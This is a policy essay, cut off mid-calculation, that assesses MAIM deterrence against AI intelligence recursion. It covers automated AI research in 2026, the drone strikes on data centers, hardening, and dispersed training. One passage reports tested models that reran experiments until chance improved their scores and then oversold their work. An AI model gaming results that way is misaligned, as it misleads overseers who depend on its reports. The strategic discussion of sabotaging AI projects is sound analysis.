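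### An intelligence recursion as the red line

The calculation assumed that a site either hosts a dangerous project or doesn't. MAIM's proponents try to use the intelligence recursion to draw that distinction. Hendrycks and Khoja contrast it with today's AI-assisted research, in which people still take part. In a post that MIRI's essay quotes, Hendrycks described "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research." He expected a recursion to take months and thought rivals could discern and disrupt it.

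In that essay, Abecassis sets three conditions for a good red line. A state must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, and its rivals must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. He thinks a recursion meets these conditions badly, especially the one on monitoring, partly because progress toward it is gradual. Each new model speeds up researchers a little more, so a state can advance in steps too small to justify a response. Strategists call this "salami slicing" and know it from disputes over Ukraine and Taiwan.

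Another objection is that the warning comes very late. A company may legitimately use AI agents to write software on their own, and that work could be a short step from a decisive weapon. Deterrence would then require closer monitoring and faster reactions than any state can manage.

Drawing the line earlier, at the capabilities that make automated research possible rather than at the research itself, poses a different problem because developers don't know in advance what a new model will be able to do. Abecassis gives the example that developers have failed to predict how good the next model would be at finding software vulnerabilities. A model can also improve a lot after its main training, through further training or through software that lets it use tools and work in steps. Skills also develop together, so a company that sets out to build the best programming model will probably also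 make it better at AI research, even if that wasn't the goal.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection that warning would come too late with their forecast that a recursion would take months to years. If drawing the line at a recursion still proves too late, they say, states could use transparency measures to enforce earlier lines with wider safety margins.

Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never specified how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has chosen to test the threshold. Courts likewise enforce laws that depend on words such as "reasonable." Hendrycks and Khoja admit that a line can be too vague, and they reject "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as a threshold for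 that reason. But they think states could start from an ambiguous line and clarify it through continuing talks. If talks failed, they think the rival would learn from an early, mild act of sabotage that it had gone too far.

### Automated AI research in 2026

When Abecassis and Hendrycks argued in 2025, neither had much data on how AI would take over AI research. AI companies have since published a good deal about their own use of AI.

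Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its research and development its model Claude does, and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, chat messages and other documents from July 2026, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator graded the contribution from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (fully autonomous). In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work involved "collaboration" between AI and staff or a higher level of AI involvement, but none of it was fully autonomous.

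OpenAI describes a similar stage. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI's agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up a system. By November, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents could complete unaided 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference.

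Neither company has crossed the red line as Hendrycks and Khoja define it. Outside tests also found important gaps. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both oversold their work in their reports. A spy who stole only those reports would have concluded that AI had started to make real discoveries.

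AI models are improving much faster at tasks whose answers a computer can check than at tasks that require judgment. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it. In METR's original plot, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR reported in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. A project is not a recursion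 if it still needs people to decide which experiments are worth running, however much code its agents write.

An AI project can be moving very fast. Between August and October 2026, METR spent eleven weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

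### What outsiders learned, and when

The METR study is also the best available test of how well anyone can observe progress, because its investigators had access that no foreign intelligence service could count on. Even with that access, they could not reach a firm conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about how to combine it.

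They also differed over a threshold Anthropic had set for itself. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but find it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been passed. If people who can read a company's internal data disagree about whether it has crossed its own threshold, a government across the Pacific is unlikely to judge this any better.

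Public statements lagged behind the private evidence. Anthropic's public report in August put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of 2. In a private version, the company said it was plausible that the factor exceeded 2, although it suspected that its central estimate, just below 2, was too high. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR later calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The difference between the two versions need not imply dishonesty, since they are close and the estimates are rough. But if a rival had promised sabotage at a factor of 2, that difference would have mattered a great deal, and the company would have had a strong reason to publish the lower figure or none.

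Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration becomes clear only when one includes models that Anthropic had not released. From public models alone, one could argue that there had been a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

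Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. Arnold's espionage problem arises here too, because the facts that show how far a project has got would often also help a competitor catch up. A company therefore has a commercial reason to hide them even when it fears no attack.

Progress in 2026 has been largely gradual, as Abecassis expected. The share of work that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, without any single event that a rival could have identified as crossing a threshold. The evidence on the time available is more favorable to Hendrycks and Khoja, because the approach to automated research has taken many months so far and companies have reported on it as it happened. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's index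 that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. That would give governments about a year to prepare. This evidence doesn't measure how fast a recursion would go once it had begun, since nobody has run one.

Even a recursion that took months could leave a rival little time to act. METR's inquiry took eleven weeks with a company's cooperation. If a recursion lasted six months and a rival began investigating on the first day, an equally long inquiry would leave about fifteen weeks to agree on and carry out a response. A rival relying on spies would probably start later and need longer. If the recursion took two years, the delay would hardly matter.

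### Ambiguous lines and unobservable events

The reply about ambiguity works better for cyberattacks than for AI research. When a power grid fails across half a country, everyone knows something has happened, and the only doubt is whether it was bad enough to trigger retaliation. A rival may not notice a recursion at all. Uncertainty about where the line lies can still deter an attacker, who may prefer to stay well short of it. But a developer that expects nobody to notice has little reason to stay short of any line, whether vague or precise.

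Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, calls this the problem of threshold observability. After the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on special paper filters. Some senior American officials still did not believe their country's nuclear monopoly was over until they saw other intelligence. Rehman expects no equivalent of the filters for superintelligence. Neither side is likely to know when the threshold has been crossed or when a loop of self-improvement has properly begun, and people may take some time to agree that a system counts as superintelligent at all.

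If anything, the comparison understates MAIM's difficulty. The filters detected a bomb that had already exploded, whereas MAIM requires a rival to act before the finished system exists. The closer nuclear parallel is the search for reactors and enrichment plants, which have few innocent uses at the relevant scale. Rehman also notes that technologies with broad uses, such as electricity, took years or decades to change the balance of power. If superintelligence spread through an economy and an army that slowly, a rival that recognized it late might still have time to respond. This only slightly helps MAIM's proponents, who argue for sabotage because they fear the advantage would be sudden and overwhelming.

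Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the fabrication of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, instead of trying to recognize a recursion. A rival can observe a large concentration of chips without knowing what they compute. But this line would also forbid a great deal of harmless and useful AI, and a state that enforced it by sabotage would be attacking projects it could not show to be dangerous.

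## Whether a located site can be reached and damaged

A state that draws a red line, whether at recursive self-improvement or at a large concentration of chips, also needs some way to enforce it. A government that knows where a campus is may lack the means to damage it, or may have the means but decide that the likely retaliation makes an attack too dangerous. There was no direct evidence on either point until March 2026, when Iran attacked three data centers in the Persian Gulf, apparently the first time a military had deliberately targeted data centers from the air.

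### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

Iranian drones damaged three facilities of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The attacks came on March 1, soon after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. Drones directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a nearby strike damaged the one in Bahrain, according to an Amazon statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The company reported structural damage, interrupted power and, in places, water damage from firefighting.

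*Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. Fortune (2026) notes that the outages stayed local, whereas earlier software faults at AWS had disrupted services around the world.

Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). American forces do run some of their computing on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for certain intelligence work. A week after the strikes, Kahn could not establish whether they had interrupted any of that work. Iran clearly knew where the buildings were, but the only effects visible from outside were on banks, shops and their customers.

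Amazon's forecasts for the repairs got worse. In March it expected a "prolonged" recovery, and at the end of April it said the work would take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. On September 15 it announced that it could not restore data stored only in one of its three UAE zones (groups of data centers, each with its own power supply). Haranas reports that Amazon's whole Bahrain region was effectively offline, although most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or copied data.

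The March drones did not cause all the damage in Bahrain. Cruise missiles struck the site months later, and Iranian state media then called it "destroyed," according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The UAE zone is therefore better evidence of what drones alone can do. The threat remains, since Iran has named the UAE's largest planned AI campus as a target and exchanged new strikes with the United States in September.

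The attacks show that a military can disable a known commercial data center cheaply, and that the owner may need more than half a year to restore it. Their implications for a frontier campus in Indiana or Inner Mongolia are much less clear. Amazon's sites were ordinary cloud facilities within a few hundred kilometers of Iran, in countries without nuclear weapons, and the war had already started. A state that wanted to stop an American or Chinese training run in peacetime would have to strike a much more distant target, and would be starting a war by doing so.

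Training campuses have the same physical weakness. They depend on cooling and power equipment that stands in the open, so an attack can take a site offline without directly hitting the halls that hold the chips. Fences, cameras and guards keep out spies and intruders but don't stop aircraft. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London who had discussed such risks with many senior officials, told Kahn that "basically no one" was thinking about them systematically.

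### The case against hardening

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that owners cannot easily fix this. They say no existing defense can protect a surface data center from hypersonic missiles, which are very fast and can maneuver in flight. They also say an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build, cost several hundred billion dollars, and be hard to cool and expand. All of these claims have some support, but some are stronger than others.

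The claim about missiles is probably right, and the Gulf strikes suggest that a nearby attacker can use less advanced weapons. Brookings lists reinforced construction, anti-drone jamming and air defense as possible protections, but warns that they are costly and may fail against sustained swarms of cheap drones. Even an imperfect defense, though, makes an attack riskier for the state that orders it, because the state has to send more missiles. If disabling a campus takes four hits, an attacker needs four missiles when there is no defense, eight on average when the defense stops half of them, and forty when it stops 90%. A state would find it hard to pass off forty missiles aimed at one campus as a limited warning.

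The claim about time is the strongest of the four. Builders have finished the largest surface campuses in under two years, so building underground, if it takes three to five times as long, would take roughly six to ten years. An owner who built underground in six years would finish four years behind one who built on the surface in two. If the capacity of the largest surface site kept doubling every ten months, as it has recently, it would grow about 28-fold in those four years. That pace can hardly last so long, but even a two-year delay would be a serious handicap in a race. A rival could also watch the digging and attack before the bunker was ready.

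Estimates of the cost of building underground differ widely. Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* gives figures, which appear to come from the bunker builder Survival Condo, of about twice the cost of surface construction, and perhaps $200 million for a concrete shelter the size of a Manhattan city block, before energy, cooling and servers. Epoch AI assumes that a gigawatt of surface capacity costs $38 billion, most of it for things that cost much the same above or below ground, such as chips. If a one-gigawatt campus needed ten of the $200 million shelters, they would add $2 billion, or about 5%.

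The two estimates probably describe different structures. A concrete shelter that keeps out drones and debris is much cheaper than a cavern deep enough to survive a major power's heaviest weapons. A bunker company also has an interest in making its product sound affordable. At Epoch AI's price, several hundred billion dollars would buy a surface campus of around eight gigawatts, so that estimate seems to be for either an enormous site or a very deep one. An owner worried about a neighbor's drones could get useful protection for far less.

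A bunker that uses a gigawatt of electricity has to release a gigawatt of heat, whatever its depth, through equipment that is at the surface or connects to it. A rival could therefore interrupt the work by damaging this equipment, without reaching the chips. The chips are the most expensive part of the site, and the owner would still have them and could restart after repairs. Expansion is also harder than on the surface, where the owner can add another building. Each new generation of chips uses more power in the same space, and a bunker's builders have to guess years in advance how much power and cooling it will need.

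These objections are most convincing against burying an entire frontier campus. They are weaker if the owner only wants to protect one training run, because a run of 10^26 operations needs about 27 megawatts of current Nvidia chips for 90 days. A bunker that small would be much quicker to dig and easier to cool. It would mainly suit a follower that already knows what to train.

### Plans for protected sites

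The UAE is the clearest case of an owner trying to protect a giant AI site. It had planned a 5-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi, about four times the size of Colossus 2, on a single site of ten square miles. After the war, in which Iran hit the UAE, the country began quietly revising the plan, according to six people familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new design consists of smaller, hardened sites spread over a wider area. A Thai news report, posttoday's *UAE ทบทวนแผนดาต้าเซ็นเตอร์ AI หลังถูกอิหร่านโจมตีโครงสร้างพื้นฐาน* (2026), adds that the design will probably include defenses against drones and missiles.

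*UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports that the planners are also considering underground construction for the project. In November, il Giornale's *Strutture sotterranee, l’idea degli Emirati per proteggere la propria economia* (2026) still described it as an idea, for fuel depots as well as AI data centers. Meanwhile, the original project went ahead. According to The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, the developer, Khazna, said in September that it would deliver the first 200 megawatts in the fourth quarter and had seen no slowdown in demand. Two hundred megawatts is enough for seven simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations each on current Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI, which was due to take a fifth of the full campus, had still not signed a lease.

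In May 2026, Soliman argued in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* that Iran had tried and failed to create hesitation about the UAE's plans. Four months later, the country's ambition seemed intact, although the attacks had affected the layout. This is a problem for MAIM, whose supporters hope that exposed states will hold back, because the UAE carried on and began making itself less exposed. It is only one case, however, and Iran was punishing support for the American military rather than demanding that anyone stop developing AI.

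RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for buildings that would protect finished models from theft and manipulation by the most capable foreign governments, but not from missiles. The design divides the computing into strictly separated parts, uses devices that let data pass in only one direction, and uses mathematical proofs to check that critical components behave as intended. RAND thinks builders could start today with proven technology, though the design is meant for running models rather than training them.

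### Building frontier campuses abroad

How easily a rival can reach a site also depends on which country it is in. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. According to Brookings, companies might want to build there because Gulf states offer cheap energy, quick permits and capital, while in parts of the United States a new site can wait years for a grid connection and some counties have stopped approving data centers. Data centers that answer users' questions benefit from being close to those users, but training can happen almost anywhere, so companies have more freedom to keep training at home.

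Brookings sees several risks in siting frontier training abroad. Foreign agents might steal a model's weights or tamper with a system. The host government might use its laws to demand access to data, or use its control of the site as leverage in a dispute. Unlike these risks, physical danger cannot be removed by an agreement with the host. An agreement with the UAE, for example, could commit it to respect an American company's property but would not bind Iran.

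A state that wants to threaten American AI would probably find a data-center campus abroad easier to attack than one in Ohio. The attacker may be closer and would not have to strike American soil, and the host may have no nuclear weapons. Washington could try to deter an attack by promising to defend the site. Brookings warns that concentrating training clusters abroad could lead to such commitments, and compares this with American dependence on Taiwan's chip factories.

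During 2026 the Trump administration made it easier for certain Emirati companies to buy advanced chips, but by November Trump was looking to ban American firms from building AI data centers in foreign countries, according to Hale (2026), in *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*. Such a ban would help MAIM in one way, because so much about American campuses is in public files that outsiders could study them more easily. It would also hinder MAIM, because a rival could attack those campuses only by striking the territory of a nuclear power.

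Moving the sites to the United States would not make them physically stronger. Defense.info, a defense commentary site, argues that data centers a few miles from the Pentagon have the same vulnerability Iran exposed in the Gulf, in more concentrated form. It adds that once a data center contributes meaningfully to military activity, having commercial and military work in the same building becomes a liability. A rival could use that mix to justify an attack, much as Iran did.

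### Hundreds of targets

A state might be able to destroy one campus and still be unable to stop its rival. Michael Mazarr of RAND raises this objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, as he and two colleagues had in an earlier essay. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit "hundreds of AI-related targets" in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and he concludes that the basic threat behind MAIM is not credible.

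Whether "hundreds" is right depends on the attacker's goal. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's database accounted for 44% of the world's AI computing in September 2026, so an attempt to cripple a superpower's whole AI industry could well involve hundreds of buildings, and more if it included power plants and chip factories. MAIM's proponents mostly have a single project in mind. If one company is running a recursion at two or three campuses, the attacker has few targets, at least until the company spreads the work across other sites. Mazarr's objection is therefore stronger against a threat to hold back a whole country than against a threat to interrupt its leading laboratory.

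Even a few located data centers would be hard to attack with conventional missiles, because the defender cannot tell from a long-range missile's path whether it carries a nuclear warhead. A few missiles heading for Tennessee could look like the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker could announce its limited aims in advance, but the defender would have only minutes to decide whether to believe the announcement. A strike on a Chinese data center would raise the same fear in Beijing.

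Mazarr also thinks a state could escape the threat by reaching superintelligence before anyone attacked, then using its new abilities to block any attack. This assumes a sudden and decisive advantage, which Mazarr himself considers unlikely, so the argument works better as a criticism of MAIM on its own terms than as a forecast. If MAIM's proponents are right about how quickly a recursion could change the balance, the opportunity to attack could close just as quickly.

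Several RAND researchers want to make sabotage harder. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, and that the United States hide, disperse, defend and harden parts of its own. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller also want a more resilient AI industry in order to deter conflict. Both proposals would remove the vulnerability that MAIM's supporters want to preserve.

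### Retaliation against the saboteur

Wildeford and Delaney's main objection is that the victim can deter the attack. They cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders would have to consider that possibility before launching a cyberattack on an American project, and even more so before firing a missile at it. They might decide to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

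Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM by citing much the same American position as evidence that a vague red line can work. But that red line protects American infrastructure, possibly including the data centers that MAIM requires China to threaten. If the warning has deterred large cyberattacks until now, it should also deter maiming attacks. Its vagueness adds to the saboteur's risk, because the saboteur cannot know how much damage is safe to do.

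The saboteur's choice comes down to a simple comparison. Let *r* be the amount by which sabotage reduces the chance of domination by the rival, and *e* the amount by which it increases the chance of nuclear war. If *D* and *W* stand for how bad the leaders consider domination and nuclear war, sabotage makes sense to them when

*r* × *D* > *e* × *W*.

Suppose leaders think domination would be half as bad as nuclear war. Covert sabotage that reduces the chance of domination by 10 percentage points is then worth doing if it adds less than 5 points to the chance of nuclear war. A missile strike that reduces the chance of domination by 30 points is worth doing if it adds less than 15. The strike is still the worse choice if it adds over 10 points more to the chance of nuclear war than the sabotage does. These numbers are invented, and leaders would disagree about all of them, but they illustrate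 how a defender can make an attack less worthwhile. Hardening a site shrinks the attack's effect on the chance of domination (*r*), and threatening retaliation increases the added chance of nuclear war (*e*).

A successful attack may also achieve less than the attacker hopes, because the owner can rebuild the site or move the training to another one and resume from a stored copy of the weights.

### Sabotage without missiles

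MAIM's proponents can accept much of this and reply that sabotage doesn't require missiles. Cyberattacks, help from insiders and pressure on supply chains may be enough, given the lax security and fragile chip supply that Hendrycks and Khoja point to. The commenter close to the MAIM paper, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, adds that stealing a model's weights is arguably a maiming attack too, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft destroys nothing, so it may be less likely to provoke a war, but it also spreads the most dangerous models to more governments.

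Cyber sabotage is the best answer to the problem of escalation, and it has a precedent. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges and came to light in 2010, did not lead to open war, although most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the case is weak evidence about sabotage between nuclear powers. China and Russia have reason to try something similar against AI. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, describes AI data centers as tempting targets for theft or sabotage by both countries.

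Covert sabotage is less useful for deterrence than for causing delay. A developer whose training run fails may blame its own software, and it will not back down from a threat it doesn't know about. If the saboteur reveals what it did, it gives up deniability and risks retaliation. It could instead warn the other government privately, and that government might take the warning seriously after a few unexplained failures. But a warning detailed enough to be convincing would also help the developer find and fix the weakness.

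Better security could also reduce these threats faster than concrete could reduce the threat from missiles. Companies can improve access controls and screen employees without moving a campus, and RAND's secure design suggests how far they could go to protect finished models. Research is harder to secure because many people and AI agents need to change the code every day. Poor security in 2026 therefore supports MAIM, but companies have commercial reasons to fix it even if no government asks them to.

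Supply chains are harder to secure, but pressure on them works slowly. Blocking new chips can delay a campus still under construction or the next generation of models, but it doesn't affect chips already installed. If a recursion takes only a few months, an embargo imposed at its start may have no effect until it is over. The United States restricts chip sales to China by law, without attacking anyone. China would probably need a blockade or worse to cut off the American supply from Taiwan, which would be near the top of the escalation ladder.

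## Dispersed compute and the number of targets

An owner who cannot wait years for a bunker can spread a project over several sites instead. AI companies already do this for reasons unrelated to sabotage. The protection it gives depends on how many sites the project can lose and still continue.

### Why training favored one site

In the most common form of training, each chip takes a share of a batch of data and calculates how to change the model's weights to fit that share better. The chips then average their results, make the same change to every copy of the weights, and move on to the next batch. They have to exchange data several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. One slow part leaves all the other chips idle, as Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, explains in the company's *From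 Wisconsin to Atlanta*.

Distance slows the exchange in two ways. A signal needs about 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000 km of optical fiber, and a long connection usually carries less data per second than a short one. Microsoft gives chips at its Fairwater sites connections of 800 gigabits per second (Gbps) and puts the servers on two floors to shorten the cables (*Infinite scale*, 2025). A home internet connection uploads at about 0.06 Gbps. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in the ordinary way over such connections would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

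### Linked campuses

The largest training runs were the first to outgrow single buildings. A cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs "inevitably spans" several buildings, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), though neighboring buildings can share one fast network. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings and that Nvidia has tested training a model with 340 billion weights in two data centers 1,000 km apart.

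In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked its new Fairwater site in Atlanta to the one in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. A dedicated fiber network lets sites in different states work on a single training job. Microsoft cites the availability of land and power as its reason. Microsoft's Mark Russinovich said that training now needs "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that."

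To see how far companies could disperse training, Epoch AI modeled a hypothetical run that draws 10 gigawatts for about 100 days. Its 23 sites are near existing gas power plants in the eastern United States and are connected by 4,800 km of fiber. Each batch takes about five seconds to process, after which the sites exchange data. To keep these exchanges from lengthening the run by more than 5%, each must finish within a quarter of a second. The signal takes 24 milliseconds of that to travel, and the data can be sent in the remaining time if each connection carries 6 million Gbps, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

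### Synchronizing less often

Another approach works over much slower connections. Each site trains its own copy of the model alone for a while, and the sites then merge their copies. Researchers demonstrated this in 2023 with a method called DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication."

Let θ be the shared weights after the last merger, and let θ₁ to θ_M be the weights at the M sites after each has trained alone for H steps. The average change is

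Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + … + (θ − θ_M)] / M,

and the new shared weights are θ − αΔ. If α is 1, this is simply the average of all the copies. DiLoCo also carries over part of the previous change, which produces a better model. The sites communicate once every H steps instead of at every step, and the 2023 experiments went as high as 500 steps with only a small loss of quality.

Training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows, because copies of the model that train separately diverge. Epoch AI estimates that eight sites need about 1.5 times as much computing as one to reach the same result. If each further eightfold increase in sites also multiplies the computing needed by 1.5, ten sites need 1.6 times as much as one, and 10,000 need six times as much.

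Newer versions seem to have reduced this penalty. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) reports that training across eight groups of chips matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion weights. At each step, the groups compress and send only a small part of the model, and they keep computing while the data travel. In a simulation of a model with 5 billion weights trained across eight data centers, this method required 0.84 Gbps of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gbps for ordinary training.

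Google has also tried this over real distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gbps. Training was more than 20 times faster than with ordinary methods over such connections, but the paper calls that comparison "somewhat contrived," since anyone planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth.

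The feature most useful against sabotage was designed to handle broken hardware. A central program merges the copies that arrive and does not wait for the others. In most of Google's experiments it needed only one copy to proceed, so training could continue with one of eight groups. When the researchers simulated the loss of whole groups, the run continued without them and let them rejoin later. The central program is still a weak point, although the owner could restart it from a saved copy.

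### Training over the internet

Small companies and volunteers have gone further and train models over ordinary internet connections. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe the largest finished run of this kind they knew of, which produced a model with 72 billion weights. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. They alternated 20 minutes of training with 70 seconds of exchanging results, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. To keep the exchange short, each participant sent only 64 of every 4,096 numbers, rounded them heavily, and saved what it had left out for later rounds.

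The resulting model scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) also compares it to a standard model of 2023 or 2024. *Agora* (2026) describes a smaller run that Pluralis Research finished with 330 contributors, who mostly used consumer chips.

The table estimates each run's size using the usual rule of six operations per weight per token (a word or part of a word).

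| Run | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Chips computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Chips computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 63% of a run in one data center |

Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports a run with 100 billion weights at about 65% of data-center speed, but it was an early run and not a finished model.

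Covenant-72B would have needed about 210 times as much training compute to reach 10^26 operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than that. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the compute used in training runs over the internet had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If the 20-fold growth continued, internet runs would reach 10^26 operations in less than two years. Epoch AI is optimistic about bandwidth but doubts that volunteer projects can gather enough chips to catch up with the frontier this decade.

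A government or a large company already has the chips but lacks experience with these methods at frontier scale, where an unexpected loss of quality could waste months. In October 2026, *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* still described long-distance networks as slow and unreliable for training. But some of the difficulties it lists, such as firewalls and incompatible software at different institutions, would affect a single owner much less.

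### Generating answers elsewhere

Reinforcement learning is easier to disperse. The model generates answers, a grader scores them, and updates to the weights make the better ones more likely. Generating the answers usually takes more chip time than the updates, and the chips that generate them need only a recent copy of the weights. Epoch AI notes that a copy two to five updates old is often good enough.

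The company Prime Intellect coordinated the INTELLECT-2 run across more than 800 machines. Generating answers took four times as much computing as training, so about four fifths of the work could have been done almost anywhere. *TensorHub* (2026) reports a test closer to commercial practice, in which the model was trained in one data center and generated answers in another. The system sent new weights between them efficiently enough to cut each training step from 68 seconds to 60.

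An attacker who disables some of the sites that write answers slows such a run without stopping it. The site that updates the weights is a better target, but if it does only a fifth of the computing, its owner can replace it more easily than a whole campus.

### More targets, but not hidden ones

Dispersing compute can give a rival more targets without hiding any of them, but critics of MAIM often treat dispersal as a kind of concealment. Wildeford and Delaney mention distributed computing, along with underground data centers, as an advance that could let a project proceed in relative secrecy. Arnold's article in AI Frontiers lists decentralized development among the reasons rivals will struggle to observe each other.

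The smallest of the 23 sites in Epoch AI's hypothetical network would draw 300 megawatts, slightly more than the combined capacity of the four densely cooled buildings at Horinger, which analysts measured from orbit. Every site would need cooling equipment and a large supply of power, and the fiber between sites would need permits in several states. A rival would have to find 23 sites instead of one, but it could use the same methods for each. Epoch AI also considers computing easy to track when it is spread across many smaller but still large data centers linked by dedicated fiber.

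Linking campuses therefore makes a project harder for rivals to disable, but does little to hide the decisive sites. It also makes the purpose of each site harder to judge, because Microsoft can use its network to move different kinds of work between sites. A rival who knew where every campus was might still not know which of them a dangerous project was using that week.

Dispersal starts to hide a project only when the sites are small. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that train across several clusters from communities that train over the internet, and only the second group uses machines that would escape notice from above. A determined state could combine the two approaches. A run of 10^26 operations takes 27 megawatts on current Nvidia chips. Split across ten sites, with the 1.6-fold penalty, it would take a little over 4 megawatts at each site,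 which is well within the range of ordinary data centers.

### A ten-site calculation

Suppose an attacker has an 80% chance of disabling any site it attacks, and success at one site does not affect the chances at another. An attack on a project housed at a single site would then stop the project 80% of the time.

Now spread the project over ten sites and let it continue on any one of them. The attacker has to disable all ten, and the chance of that is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If the project needs any three sites, it stops when none, one or two survive:

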